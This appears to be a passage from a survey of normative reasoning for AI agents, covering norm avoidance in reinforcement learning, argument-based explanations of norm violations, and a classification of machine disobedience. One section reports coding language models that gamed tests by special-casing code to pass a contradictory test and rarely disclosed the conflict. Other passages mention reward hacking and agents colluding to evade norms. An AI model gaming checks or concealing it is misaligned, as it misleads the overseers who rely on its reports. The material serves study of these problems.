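The agent learns separate Q-values for each signal. For C, D and V, these values record the worst result along a path instead of the sum of the results, because a defeated norm in these environments stays defeated and produces a −1 at every later step. Adding these up would make a longer route look worse than a shorter one, and the agent would seem responsible for the defeat merely because it took the longer route. The drawback is that one violation of a norm counts the same as ten, so Alcaraz suggests adding up violations when their number or duration matters.

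An agent is responsible for a norm's defeat if it chooses an action when another available action has a higher Q-value for D. At the tram stop, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for the exception. For the car at the obstacle, the norm is already defeated and every action has a value of −1, so the car is not responsible. The agent remembers its responsibility in later steps. Another signal, C†, is −1 only if the agent expects not to comply with a norm and is responsible for its defeat. Because C† depends on the Q-values for C and D, the agent must learn those first.

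This test is strict because the alternatives include giving up the task. In the taxi game, a taxi can be late only if it has a passenger, so it could always avoid lateness by refusing to pick anyone up. A taxi that accepts a customer in the evening is therefore responsible for the exception even if it did not delay on purpose.

### Three ways of choosing an action

All three of Alcaraz's remedies choose actions lexicographically, like Neufeld's norm-guided agent, but they add criteria between violations and reward.

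| Priority | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewest violations | Fewest violations | Fewest violations |
| 2 | Least non-compliance after self-made exceptions | Least non-compliance after self-made exceptions | The same, unless another goal excuses it |
| 3 | Highest reward | Most goals reached | Most goals reached |
| 4 | – | Least non-compliance of any kind | Least non-compliance of any kind |
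| 5 | – | Highest reward | Highest reward |

*Lex* is enough to make the tram leave on time. The tram can stay at the stop, leave late and then speed, or leave on time. None of these involves a violation, so all three pass the first criterion. The second criterion rules out leaving late and then speeding, because the tram would be using an exception it had created. Of the two remaining options, leaving on time has the higher reward. *Lex* doesn't need labelled goals, which saves the designer work.

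However, Lex ignores exceptions that the agent did not create. If the road is blocked but there is a longer detour, driving on the pavement and taking the detour tie on the first two criteria, and the car takes the pavement because it is quicker.

*Lex-C* adds the goals and a general preference for compliance. Both routes reach the destination, but the car takes the detour because only that route complies. Goals have to rank above general compliance, since a car with no detour would otherwise stay where it is rather than drive on the pavement.

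*Lex-O* excuses an agent that creates an exception to a norm while pursuing another goal. If the device in the energy network shares with its neighbours and then buys from the grid, Lex-C rules out the purchase as non-compliance that follows an exception the device created. Lex-O checks whether the agent has taken an action that was the best available for reaching some goal, minimised violations, and was not expected to lead to non-compliance with a norm the agent had defeated. Sharing meets these conditions, and the agent remembers this, so Lex-O does not rule out the purchase on those grounds.

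With these remedies, an agent has to learn more than Neufeld's agent does, which has only two sets of Q-values. Lex-C needs four sets for each norm, plus one for each goal and one for reward, which makes 15 for three norms and two goals. The designer also has to specify the goals, although Alcaraz suggests that algorithms for discovering subgoals might eventually do this.

Lex-C and Lex-O also make every exception a last resort. General compliance ranks above reward, so an agent uses an exception only if it cannot reach as many goals without it. At dinner, such an agent would eat asparagus with a fork whenever one was on the table, even though the exception expressly permits using fingers. This suits exceptions for emergencies but defeats the purpose of exceptions meant to give people a free choice.

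The strict ranking causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A small chance of non-compliance after a self-made exception outweighs any number of goals, much as a small risk of collision keeps the self-driving car of Neufeld and colleagues in its garage. Alcaraz proposes a tolerance margin at each step. *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli, goes further and uses two parameters, reluctance and prudence, to shift an agent between pursuing results and always following norms. These parameters govern whether the agent complies with a norm, but they would not necessarily stop it from avoiding the norm, since the taxi waited for evening even under the strict rule.

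### Results in six small environments

The test environments vary three factors: whether the agent or an outside cause defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant path leads to the main goal, and whether there is a second goal that the agent can reach compliantly but only by defeating the norm. Alcaraz drops two of the eight combinations, because pursuing a second goal cannot defeat a norm that an outside cause has already defeated.

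| Case | Norm defeated by | Compliant path to main goal | Second goal | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked road, no detour | Outside cause | No | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Blocked road, detour | Outside cause | Yes | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Energy network | Agent | No | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Energy network, sharing | Agent | No | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
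| 5. Tram | Agent | Yes | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Tram at a busy stop | Agent | Yes | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In case 6 the tram has a good reason to wait, because serving the many passengers at the busy stop is a goal in itself. It can then make up the time by speeding or by shortening its next stop, where fewer people board. The correct behaviour is to wait and then shorten the next stop, and all three remedies produce it. In case 4, Lex and Lex-C share energy but do not buy any. Anyone who thinks the device shouldn't buy energy after sharing would therefore prefer Lex-C, which passes every other case.

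The "reward only" agent is a weak baseline because it ignores norms and violates them in cases 3, 4 and 6. In cases 2 and 5, however, the most rewarding behaviour involves no violation, so Neufeld's norm-guided agent, which minimises violations and then maximises reward, would choose it too. These two cases show that removing violations is not enough to prevent avoidance.

Each environment has only a few states, and every action has a predictable result. Alcaraz derived the cases and the correct answers from the definition. Lex-O's perfect score shows that the method implements the definition, but not that the definition matches what people would call avoidance or that the method works in larger environments. Alcaraz did not test the remedies on Taxi-B, where the problem first appeared.

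### Reward hacking and better-written norms

Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which a learner exploits a flaw in its reward. Because the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, the agent can score well while doing badly at the real task. The car that delays its journey to collect points for compliance is an example of reward hacking. In norm avoidance, the agent may do its task well. Taxi-B delivers its passenger, as it was rewarded for doing, but exploits a flaw in the norms, so correcting the task reward would not necessarily help. The two problems can occur together, and designers tend to discover either only when they watch a trained agent.

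Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured reward hacking in language models that write code. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that a task would count as accepted once all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Some forms of cheating resembled avoidance. A model could leave the test file alone, as instructed, and pass the contradictory test by adding a special case to its code. But the code then departed from the specification, so the model still broke an instruction, whereas Taxi-B broke no binding norm.

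In their reasoning, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in 95% of episodes, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27%. This weakens Alcaraz's argument that artificial agents cannot be insincere. The argument is plausible for an agent with only a table of Q-values and a list of goals supplied by its designer, but a remedy for language models could not rely on the models' own accounts of what they were trying to do.

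One objection to all these remedies is that designers should simply write better norms, and Ozer and Nti provide some support for it. When they added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes. These episodes included runs of two further models that had cheated 69% and 100% of the time without the added sentence.

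Alcaraz replies that more careful writing is not a plausible solution, because conceptual flaws have escaped notice many times in computing. Examples include integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it, and biased data. The coding experiment does not refute this reply, because Ozer and Nti planted the contradiction themselves and so knew which sentence would resolve it, while Alcaraz discovered the taxi's loophole by watching the agent.

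Closing a known loophole can also be hard. A law against adopting dogs during a lockdown would stop people who simply want a dog. The taxi's exception could apply only to delays that the taxi did not cause, but a monitor would then have to determine who caused the delay. The responsibility test tries to do this, so a better norm would need many of the same methods as the remedies.

The test also considers only one agent at a time. Alcaraz warns that several agents could help each other escape their norms. If one taxi blocked a road so that another could use the pavement, the second taxi would have an excuse because it did not cause the blockage, and the first would not have driven on the pavement.

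## Explaining why a norm applied and was violated

When a monitor or judge reports a violation, the people affected may want to know the reasons. People mostly ask for explanations of events that strike them as abnormal, and Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, counts violations of norms among such events. Alcaraz's taxi, stopped on the road beside an almost empty car park, shows what a full answer contains:

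- *The facts.* The taxi was on the road and had stopped.
- *The norm that the facts activated.* Stopping on the road is forbidden.
- *Why no exception held.* A taxi on duty may stop for a customer, but not when there is parking nearby.
- *Why this norm prevailed over its rivals.* No other norm told this taxi to stop. If one had, for instance to let an ambulance pass, the answer would also have to give the ranking of the two norms.

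The contract monitor can supply the facts and the norm from its network. Exceptions and competing norms are harder to supply because they concern reasons that did not determine the verdict, and a program can reach the right verdict without recording them.

### Arguments ranked by principle

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, write for designers of self-driving cars, who have to show that their choices are lawful before any accident happens. Yu and Lu want an explanation to give the reasoning behind the chosen action, the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, the principles that justify the choice, and a clear statement of what is required, optional or prohibited. They think statistics alone are not enough to win trust in a new technology.

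Their system, LeSAC, uses structured argumentation. In an abstract framework an argument is just a point in a graph, whereas here it consists of premises and the rules that lead from them to a conclusion. LeSAC has a set of accepted facts, strict rules that come from logic, and norms, which can have exceptions. The designer assigns norms to the legal or ethical principles they rest on and ranks the principles. The system then works as follows:

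1. Every accepted fact is an argument for itself. Applying a rule or norm to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a longer argument.
2. Two arguments conflict if their conclusions contradict each other, or if they require actions that the car cannot both perform.
3. The strength of an argument depends on the principle behind the last norm it uses. An attack succeeds unless the attacker is the weaker of the two.
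4. The accepted arguments form a complete set, as defined for abstract frameworks.

To explain a conclusion α, LeSAC takes an accepted argument A for α and an accepted argument B that defends A, which can be A itself. The explanation is

Exp(α) = C(A) ∪ C(B) ∪ {<}

where C(A) contains the norms used in A and the principles behind its last norms, C(B) contains the same for B, and < is the ranking among those principles.

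In the main example, a self-driving car is carrying a passenger, Roger, when it meets a dog, Pongo, in the road. Braking hard would endanger Roger. The car can instead swerve into a tree, damaging itself, or into a street lamp, damaging the lamp. One principle gives citizens' lives the highest priority while driving. A lower-priority principle values an animal's life above property as long as people are safe.

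1. Roger is a passenger, so he is a living citizen and the car must keep him safe. The car must therefore not brake hard. The last norm rests on the principle about citizens' lives.
2. Pongo is a living animal, so the car must not hurt him. The car must therefore brake hard. The last norm rests on the principle about animals.
3. The two conclusions contradict each other, and the ban on braking wins because its principle ranks higher.
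4. Since the car need not brake hard and must not hurt Pongo, it must swerve.
5. One norm now requires hitting the tree and another requires hitting the lamp. Both rest on the same principle, so the ranking cannot decide between them. The manufacturer prefers to spare the lamp, since a warranty or insurance can pay for the car. LeSAC turns this preference into strict rules under which any set of conclusions that includes hitting the lamp contradicts itself.

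The explanation for hitting the tree contains seven norms, the two principles and the ranking between them. In words, the car may not brake hard because that would endanger its passenger, and it may not hurt the dog, so it swerves.

This explanation omits the manufacturer's preference, the only reason for choosing the tree over the lamp. The definition includes only norms, but the preference is encoded in strict rules. Yu and Lu think this leaves proper room for the manufacturer's discretion, though the owner of the damaged car might disagree.

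The explanation of the ban on braking leaves out more. It consists of three norms about Roger and the principle about citizens' lives, but omits the dog, the norm that called for braking, and the ranking that defeated that norm. Because the argument for the ban defends itself, A and B are the same argument, and the explanation as defined includes nothing from the losing side. Yu and Lu supply some of the missing reasons when they paraphrase their results, but their formal definition does not meet their own requirement to give reasons against the alternatives.

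The taxi's case has the same gap. In LeSAC, an objection has to be a norm with the opposite conclusion and a high enough rank. Suppose the ban on stopping is based on the principle of keeping traffic moving, the taxi exception on the principle of serving customers, and a third norm on the principle of using free parking. Suppose also that the principles are ranked in that order, from lowest to highest. The parking norm defeats the exception and so defends the ban. One explanation for the ban consists of the ban, the parking norm, their two principles and the ranking between them. This explanation would not show the taxi company that the system had considered the exception.

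A second problem arises only when a norm has been violated. One of LeSAC's inference rules derives O(β) from O(α) and α → β. If the taxi has stopped, then "if it does not stop, β" is true for every β, because in classical logic a false statement implies anything. Read literally, the rule would turn the ban on stopping into an obligation to do everything, including stopping. Restricting the rule to implications that are true by logic alone would prevent this. The problem does not arise in Yu and Lu's examples, which concern what a car or passenger should do, because nobody in them has broken a norm.

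A list of norms can still help a reader catch mistakes. In another of their examples, a future law makes the only passenger of a self-driving car responsible as if he were driving. The explanation of why Roger, the passenger, must be sober contains two norms, that an only passenger ought to be the driver and that a driver ought to be sober. But the second norm applies only if Roger is the driver, and the first only obliges him to be. A reader who sees both norms listed can notice that the step between them is missing.

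### Explanations that survive new facts

An explanation that is correct for the recorded facts can fail when someone adds another fact. This matters in court, where each side looks for facts to overturn the other's case. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a minimal set of arguments that makes the argument for a conclusion acceptable. An explanation is stable if it remains an explanation whatever further facts the parties add.

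They build their arguments in a reduced version of defeasible logic, the family of logics that the Pac-Man supervisor uses. This version has only facts, defeasible rules and a ranking of the rules. An argument is a chain of rules, and one argument attacks another if they have opposite conclusions and the attacker's last rule is stronger. The program accepts arguments in rounds, much as it would to find a grounded extension. It accepts exactly the conclusions that defeasible logic can prove.

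Di Florio and colleagues connect this to deontic logic by treating φ as obligatory when the framework accepts an argument for φ. If the framework accepts no such argument, the opposite of φ is permitted, but only weakly, like keeping bobcats.

Their example is a simplified law on credit:

- s1: Credit activity is forbidden.
- s2: A person with a credit licence may engage in it.
- s3: So may a person acting for a principal who has a licence.
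- s4: A banned person may not engage in it.
- s5: An insolvent person is banned.

Rules s2 and s3 outrank s1, and s4 outranks all three. If the only recorded fact is that a woman has a licence, that fact and s2 explain why she may do credit business. This explanation is unstable because it fails if someone then shows that she is insolvent, which allows s5 and s4 to produce a stronger argument against her. The explanation of the prohibition based on her insolvency is stable because no rule outranks s4, so neither a licence nor a licensed principal would change the result.

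The reduced logic misrepresents the law's permissions. It has no separate form of rule for them and treats every accepted conclusion as an obligation. Because s2 concludes "credit activity", a licence would oblige its holder to engage in credit activity. An earlier paper with the same title, by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022), avoids this by using full defeasible deontic logic, which has separate rules for obligations and permissions.

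That version also includes a civil penalty of 2,000 units for unauthorised credit activity, which shows how an explanation for a violation can be unstable. If the only fact is that a person engaged in credit activity, the person owes the penalty under the rules. Adding the fact that the person holds a credit licence removes both the prohibition and the penalty. The original explanation depended on the licence not being mentioned, just as the verdict on the diner depended on the asparagus not being recorded.

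It is easy to misjudge whether a reason is stable. Governatori and colleagues list a licence as a stable reason for permission, but they do not rank it above the ban on insolvent persons. Under their rules, a licence holder who fails to make an obligatory payment becomes insolvent and is banned, so the permission can no longer be proved.

A program can check for stability, but this can take a long time because it may have to rule out every possible set of added facts. The problem is co-NP-complete, as is checking that every run of a business process complies. The simplified credit law has four relevant facts, each of which can be true, false or unrecorded, so there are 81 combinations. With 20 facts there would be about 3.5 billion.

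In real statutes, the decisive fact can also depend on another law. Governatori and colleagues cite the Australian rules that let people withhold information about certain old convictions. The rules end with an exclusion for bodies that another prescribed law requires or permits to collect information about people who work with children. An explanation of why a job applicant may stay silent is therefore unstable until it rules out that exclusion.

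The finding that the taxi committed a violation when it stopped beside the car park is stable, because nothing in Alcaraz's graph attacks the parking argument. The verdict that an on-duty taxi with no parking nearby committed no violation is unstable, because the exception no longer protects the taxi if it turns out to have stopped on a high-speed road. A stable explanation guarantees that none of the losing arguments can win later, although it doesn't list them.

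### The Normative Narrator

Neither method was connected to a running agent. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds explanations to the kind of supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues had used in Pac-Man. It replaces the supervisor's theorem prover with two programs based on answer-set programming, the technique behind Adam and Eiter's policy fixes. One is deolingo, which Cabalar and Moar (*deolingo*) describe as answer-set programming extended with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The other is xclingo, which shows how a solver derived its results.

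At each step of the game the narrator does the following:

1. It receives the agent's state and the available actions, and lists the facts that would hold under each action.
2. It adds rules about the environment and the user's norms, and for each action deolingo computes an answer set, a solution that lists the statements that hold.
3. It counts the violations in each answer set. An obligation O(p) counts if p is missing from the set, and a prohibition F(p) counts if p is in it.
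4. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and each breaks a norm, it can choose among them by a ranking of the values that the norms promote.
5. The agent picks one of the remaining actions.

The narrator can also penalise the agent while it learns, as in Neufeld's norm-guided training. Here, the penalty applies to any action with more violations than an available alternative.

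An explanation consists of sentences that the user attaches to the rules. For example, the rule that an emergency obliges an agent to be somewhere safe has the sentence "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency." When deolingo's derivation uses this rule, xclingo prints the sentence and, under it, the sentences for the rules that established the emergency. The program does not write the sentences, so a badly worded one would misdescribe a rule that works correctly.

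The test environment is a taxi game in which rain can turn into a hurricane. A hurricane counts as an emergency. Being at a shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no risk of flooding. In an emergency the taxi must be at a safe place. If it is not, it has a contrary-to-duty obligation to head for one. A taxi with a passenger must be at the destination, and until it is, it must head there. The safety norms promote the value Safety, and the passenger norms promote Duty, which ranks lower.

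In the sample explanation, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi goes west and the passenger demands to know why. The narrator's answer has two tiers, following Ralph Johnson's model of argument. The first tier lists the facts, obligations and number of violations for each available action. Going west violates three obligations because the taxi is not at a safe place, not at the destination and not heading there.

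The second tier contains the derivation. Its first branch explains an obligation that the taxi fulfilled:

1. The taxi fulfilled its obligation to head for safety, because it was going toward the shelter.
2. It had this obligation because it was not yet at a safe place.
3. It had to be at a safe place because there was an emergency.
4. There was an emergency because there was a hurricane.

The other branch shows that the broken obligation to head for the destination applied because there was a passenger in the taxi. East, north and west involve the same number of violations, so the choice depends on values. East and north promote Duty but oppose Safety, and only west promotes Safety, so the narrator tells the taxi to go west.

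One rule printed in the paper does not fit this result. Under that rule, an action opposes Safety if it leaves the taxi somewhere unsafe, and both west and east do. The sample explanation makes sense only if the rule instead tests whether the taxi is heading for safety.

The sample also does not show how the narrator explains an exception. The full set of norms includes a permission to be away from the destination in an emergency, but Neufeld and van Berkel removed it for this example to create a conflict. With the permission in place, going west would break one obligation and going east would break two, so the taxi would go west without any appeal to values. The duty to be at the destination would no longer be in force, and the narrator traces only obligations that are in force, whether fulfilled or not. That duty would therefore have no branch, and the passenger who asked about it would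 have to find the permission among the facts in the first tier.

This limitation arises because the narrator traces a solver's derivation and does not compute an argumentation framework. Without a graph in which an exception attacks a norm and another argument attacks the exception, it cannot show that a norm was challenged and reinstated. Alcaraz's judge could do this for the taxi beside the car park. Neufeld and van Berkel leave argument-based explanations to future work.

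Their experiment tested the supervision, not the explanations. They trained an agent for two million steps and ran 100 episodes with the narrator and 100 without it. The last four rows give average violations per episode.

| | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for safety | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
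| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |

The narrator eliminated violations of the two duties that required heading somewhere, and total violations fell from about 20 to 14 per episode. But the taxi delivered far fewer passengers because it sometimes waited in a safe place until the game ended.

### Answering "why this duty, despite that one?"

The passenger in the hurricane wanted to know why the taxi went west when it had a duty to go east. Such a question is contrastive, and it names the losing reason that the explanation has to deal with. Van Berkel and Straßer (2024), in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, model the answer as a conversation between a robot, which states an obligation φ, and a person, who asks "Why φ, despite ψ?" The conversation succeeds if it meets four conditions:

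1. The robot gives an argument for φ and answers every objection to it.
2. The person gives an argument for ψ and shows that the two arguments are incompatible.
3. The robot gives an argument against the one for ψ and answers every objection to that too.
4. The robot's own arguments are compatible with each other.

If the robot defends φ but the person cannot show that ψ conflicts with it, the dialogue is only "semi-successful".

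The arguments come from input/output logic, which derives obligations by applying norms to facts. One type of argument gives the facts and norms behind an obligation. The other shows that a norm is inapplicable, and so defeats every argument that uses that norm. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that, under the more cautious of their two sets of rules, the robot can answer every objection to an argument exactly when the grounded extension contains that argument. The dialogue can therefore lead a person through an argumentation framework one objection at a time, which the narrator cannot do.

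They illustrate this with a classic puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Billie ought to help her neighbours. If she goes, she ought to tell them she is coming, and if she does not go, she ought not to tell them so. Billie does not go. The robot concludes that she must not say she is coming, and Billie asks why this holds despite her duty to tell them. The robot cites the fact that she isn't going and the norm for that case. Billie replies that she ought to help, that helpers ought to announce themselves, and that she cannot both tell her neighbours she is coming and not tell them. The robot then argues that her obligations have to be consistent with her not going, so the norm about helping does not apply and no duty to announce herself follows from it. Billie has no further argument, so the dialogue succeeds.

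The robot's reply is misleading because it does not show whether Billie broke her duty to help or was excused from it. She broke it, but someone with a valid exception would also be told only that a norm is inapplicable. Van Berkel and Straßer name this as the first of five open challenges. They want an explanation to show whether a conflict comes from an exception, such as parking rights for medical staff, or from a contrary-to-duty obligation, such as a rule that people who are late must be no more than ten minutes late.

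Two of the other challenges affect the taxi. The model has no norms that grant permissions and no ranking of norms, so the taxi company could not ask why stopping was forbidden despite its permission to stop for customers. The dialogue is also hard for the person, who has to produce a formal argument for ψ and prove that it is incompatible with the robot's. A good explainer would work out what the person has misunderstood, but that would require a model of the person's beliefs.

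In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni asks why a norm applies and why someone should do A rather than B, builds the answers in a family of conditional deontic logics, and tries them out on legal examples.

### Explaining the policy behind an action

All these methods explain a verdict about an action or a duty, but not necessarily why a trained agent acted as it did. When the narrator leaves the taxi only one action, the supervisor's reasons are also the reasons for the action. If it leaves several, the taxi chooses among them by the rewards it has learned to expect, which the explanation leaves out. If the designer switches the narrator off after training, a trace can still show which norms an action broke, but the policy alone determined the action.

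When an agent plans ahead, a trace of a single state can leave out why it acted as it did. Neufeld's merchant entered a second dangerous area because the detour led through two more. A trace for that state would show that the merchant broke a norm when it had an alternative that broke none, which would make a sensible choice look like a mistake. Neufeld and van Berkel write that an explanation of such behaviour has to compare the violations the agent expects along different courses of action, and they leave this to future work. In the reverse case, Alcaraz's Taxi-B, an explanation of why the taxi was allowed to drive fast would correctly cite its lateness but omit that it had waited for evening.

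*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) bases explanations on whole courses of action. In its example, a robot goes shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the user wants, and a stronger rule against leaving with anything it hasn't paid for. It buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

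The user can ask which rules the robot follows, what it did and which rules it broke. When the user asks why something happened, the program has three kinds of answer:

- The premise is false. Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
- Nothing else was possible. Asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
- There was an alternative. The program constructs a course of action in which the thing in question does not happen, and compares the rules broken in each case.

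When the user asks why it did not leave with both items, the robot answers that it could have done so, but only by breaking more important rules. If the user asks how, it describes picking up both, paying for the watch and walking out with the unpaid glasses. When the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules. This shows that the choice between the two was arbitrary.

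These answers give the robot's actual reasons because the robot chose its plan by minimising the cost of violations, and the explanation uses the same comparison. The method relies on the strong assumptions that the robot knows its environment, that every action has a predictable result, and that the plan is optimal. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore do not consider cases where the alternative was better. If an agent learned by trial and error, the alternative would sometimes be better, and an honest explanation would have to include that fact.

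### Whether explanations help people

Kasenberg and colleagues also asked people to judge the robot's explanations. Compared with the baselines, their method made the robot seem more intelligible, helped people form a better picture of how it works, and made them trust it more to follow norms in a principled way. This is direct evidence for norm-based explanations, but it comes from a single task, and the baselines were other ways of generating explanations.

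*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared giving explanations with giving none. BDI agents choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the standard example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague who could have provided coffee was not in her office. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

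Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these led to more trust, a stronger sense of understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The study did not involve norm violations, so the result may not apply to someone who faces a penalty and has a stronger reason to read the answer. Still, it suggests that the Normative Narrator's first tier, which lists the facts and obligations for every available action, may give too much detail. It might be better to tell the passenger in the hurricane, in one sentence, that the shelter lay to the west and that safety outranks the trip to the hotel.

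Yu and Lu, Di Florio and colleagues, Neufeld and van Berkel, and van Berkel and Straßer did not test their explanations on people. Measuring people's trust and sense of understanding would be incomplete, because an explanation can increase both even when the verdict is wrong. For example, if a shop's norms omit the exception for the manager, a program can clearly explain its incorrect verdict that the manager is a thief. A more useful test would give people a mix of correct and incorrect verdicts and measure whether the explanations helped them find the errors.

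## Sorting violations by the reasons agents give

The explanations in the last section come from the system that gives the verdict, but an agent that broke a norm may have reasons of its own. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that detecting a violation is not enough without considering these reasons. If two taxis speed on the same road, a monitor reports the same violation twice, even if one is taking a patient to hospital and the other is just in a hurry. Slavkovik and colleagues design a procedure that lets an institution (the agent or program that monitors and enforces the norms) tell such cases apart and respond differently to each.

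### Four types of disobedience

They define disobedience as intentional violation and divide it into four types:

- *Direct disobedience.* A driverless taxi speeds through a 50 km/h zone to arrive sooner. It expects to escape the fine, or considers the time saved worth the money.
- *Justified exception.* The same taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. It does not mind being seen and expects the institution to waive the fine.
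- *Civil disobedience.* A social media platform bans users who post explicit content, and its automated moderator counts female nipples as explicit. Activists openly post pictures of breastfeeding and breast self-examination. They accept the bans because they want the platform to change its rule.
- *Trolling.* A car always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know that fines mean nothing to the rich.

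The activists challenge a constitutive norm, the rule that a picture of breastfeeding counts as explicit content. They can do so and still accept a ban on explicit content.

A fifth category covers unintentional violations. A taxi might speed, for example, because its map does not show a new limit.

Agents give a different kind of reason for each type of violation. An agent that offers a justification argues that it should not be sanctioned, while one that offers an excuse argues that it could not help breaking the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues reserve "explanation" for the reasons civil disobedients give, who admit that they had a choice and argue that the norm should change.

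| Type | Reason offered | Being seen | Sanction | What the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No justification | Avoids it | Avoids it | Nothing in particular |
| Exception | Justification | Indifferent | Avoids it | The norm will not apply |
| Civil | Explanation | Wants it | Accepts it | The rule will change |
| Troll | None | Wants it | Accepts it | The sanction will change |
| Unintentional | Excuse | Indifferent | Avoids it | Nothing in particular |

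The line between excuses and justifications is less clear than in the table. Slavkovik and colleagues cite an older list of excuses that includes giving priority to a conflicting norm, as the taxi with the patient does. The label matters because a justification can cancel the sanction, while an excuse usually only reduces it.

### Monitor, classify, respond

The institution keeps two sets of rules. The normative system N specifies when a norm is active, how to resolve conflicts between norms, and what counts as breaking one. The enforcement policy P specifies the sanctions and which reasons can reduce or cancel them. Every observed event gets a case record, which passes through up to three tiers:

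1. *Monitor.* The institution uses N to work out which norms were active and which of them the agent broke. If it broke none, the case closes as obedience. If it broke one, offers a valid justification and P permits a waiver, the status becomes "breached, waived" and the type is "exception".
2. *Classify.* The institution assigns every other breach to one of the remaining types.
3. *Respond.* The institution applies the response that P prescribes for that type.

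In the second tier, the institution uses the first of these rules that fits:

- The violation is unintentional if the agent has a valid excuse.
- It is civil disobedience if the agent announced it publicly, gives a valid explanation, presents it as a protest and accepts the sanction.
- It is trolling if the agent announced it publicly, offers no reason, behaves provocatively and treats the sanction as the point of the exercise.
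- Otherwise it is direct disobedience.

A reason is valid if it is relevant to the breach, fits the agent's account of what happened, and is not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the institution does not yet know the agent's reason, it tries to find out before classifying the case.

Direct disobedience leads to a sanction and an audit that may improve monitoring. An unintentional violation usually leads to a milder response and perhaps clearer information about the norm. Civil disobedients receive a sanction, but the institution records their protest for whoever reviews the norms. Trolls receive a sanction and have no say in that review, although their behaviour may show that the sanctions need to change.

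Because N is separate from P, a waived breach stays on record. If N itself made an exception for medical emergencies, the taxi with the patient would have broken no norm, and its case would close just like that of a taxi driving at 50. With the exception in P, the institution can count how often taxis speed in emergencies, look for abuse, and become stricter or more lenient without rewriting the speed limit. Of the two readings of exceptions introduced at the start, this approach follows the one on which the obligation still stands, while the taxi follows the other and expects the norm not to apply.

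### The taxi with and without a patient

Suppose the taxi drives at 70 km/h with a patient on board.

1. The institution opens a case with the time, place, speed, evidence, and the taxi's account and reason.
2. The taxi was in the 50 km/h zone, so the speed limit was active, and the taxi broke it.
3. The taxi has offered a justification, so no information is missing.
4. The institution checks the justification. The emergency is relevant, it fits the taxi's account, and no reliable evidence contradicts it.
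5. The policy permits waivers for medical emergencies. The status becomes "breached, waived", the type is "exception", and the taxi pays no fine.

If there is no patient, the first two steps are the same. The taxi can say only that it wanted to arrive sooner, which is neither a justification nor an excuse. It did not announce the violation, so this is neither civil disobedience nor trolling. The violation therefore counts as direct disobedience, and the taxi pays the fine.

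Direct disobedience is the residual category, so it also includes cases that do not belong there. If the policy had no waiver for emergencies, the system would put the taxi carrying the patient in this category along with the taxi in a hurry, even though the first had a valid justification. The system would also class an accidental violation as deliberate if the agent could not prove its excuse.

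### Whistleblowers and refused commands

Slavkovik and colleagues left out whistleblowing because it concerns privacy in particular. Four of them add it in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A machine that reports its maker's wrongdoing breaks a duty of secrecy, but the institution protects it if it had legitimate access to the information, makes a coherent claim and uses an authorised channel. The institution then replaces the machine's name with a pseudonym and investigates. The machine must first report to the company's own compliance office, and may go directly to an outside auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. The paper's text also allows the report to be escalated if the compliance office fails to act, but the formula omits this condition. Under the formula as written, a machine that itself took a non-urgent report to the auditor after the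 compliance office ignored it would face a sanction.

Refusing a command raises a different problem, because users need not justify their requests and have few sanctions to impose. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine must justify a refusal and that the user should sometimes be able to override it. A passenger could force a taxi to make an illegal U-turn by accepting liability for the violation, but could not force it to endanger other people. The paper is less consistent about danger to the user. It says that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, but its summary lets users override refusals meant for their own safety. The case record in the disobedience procedure names one actor and has no field for a passenger who has taken over liability.

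### How an agent weighs disobedience

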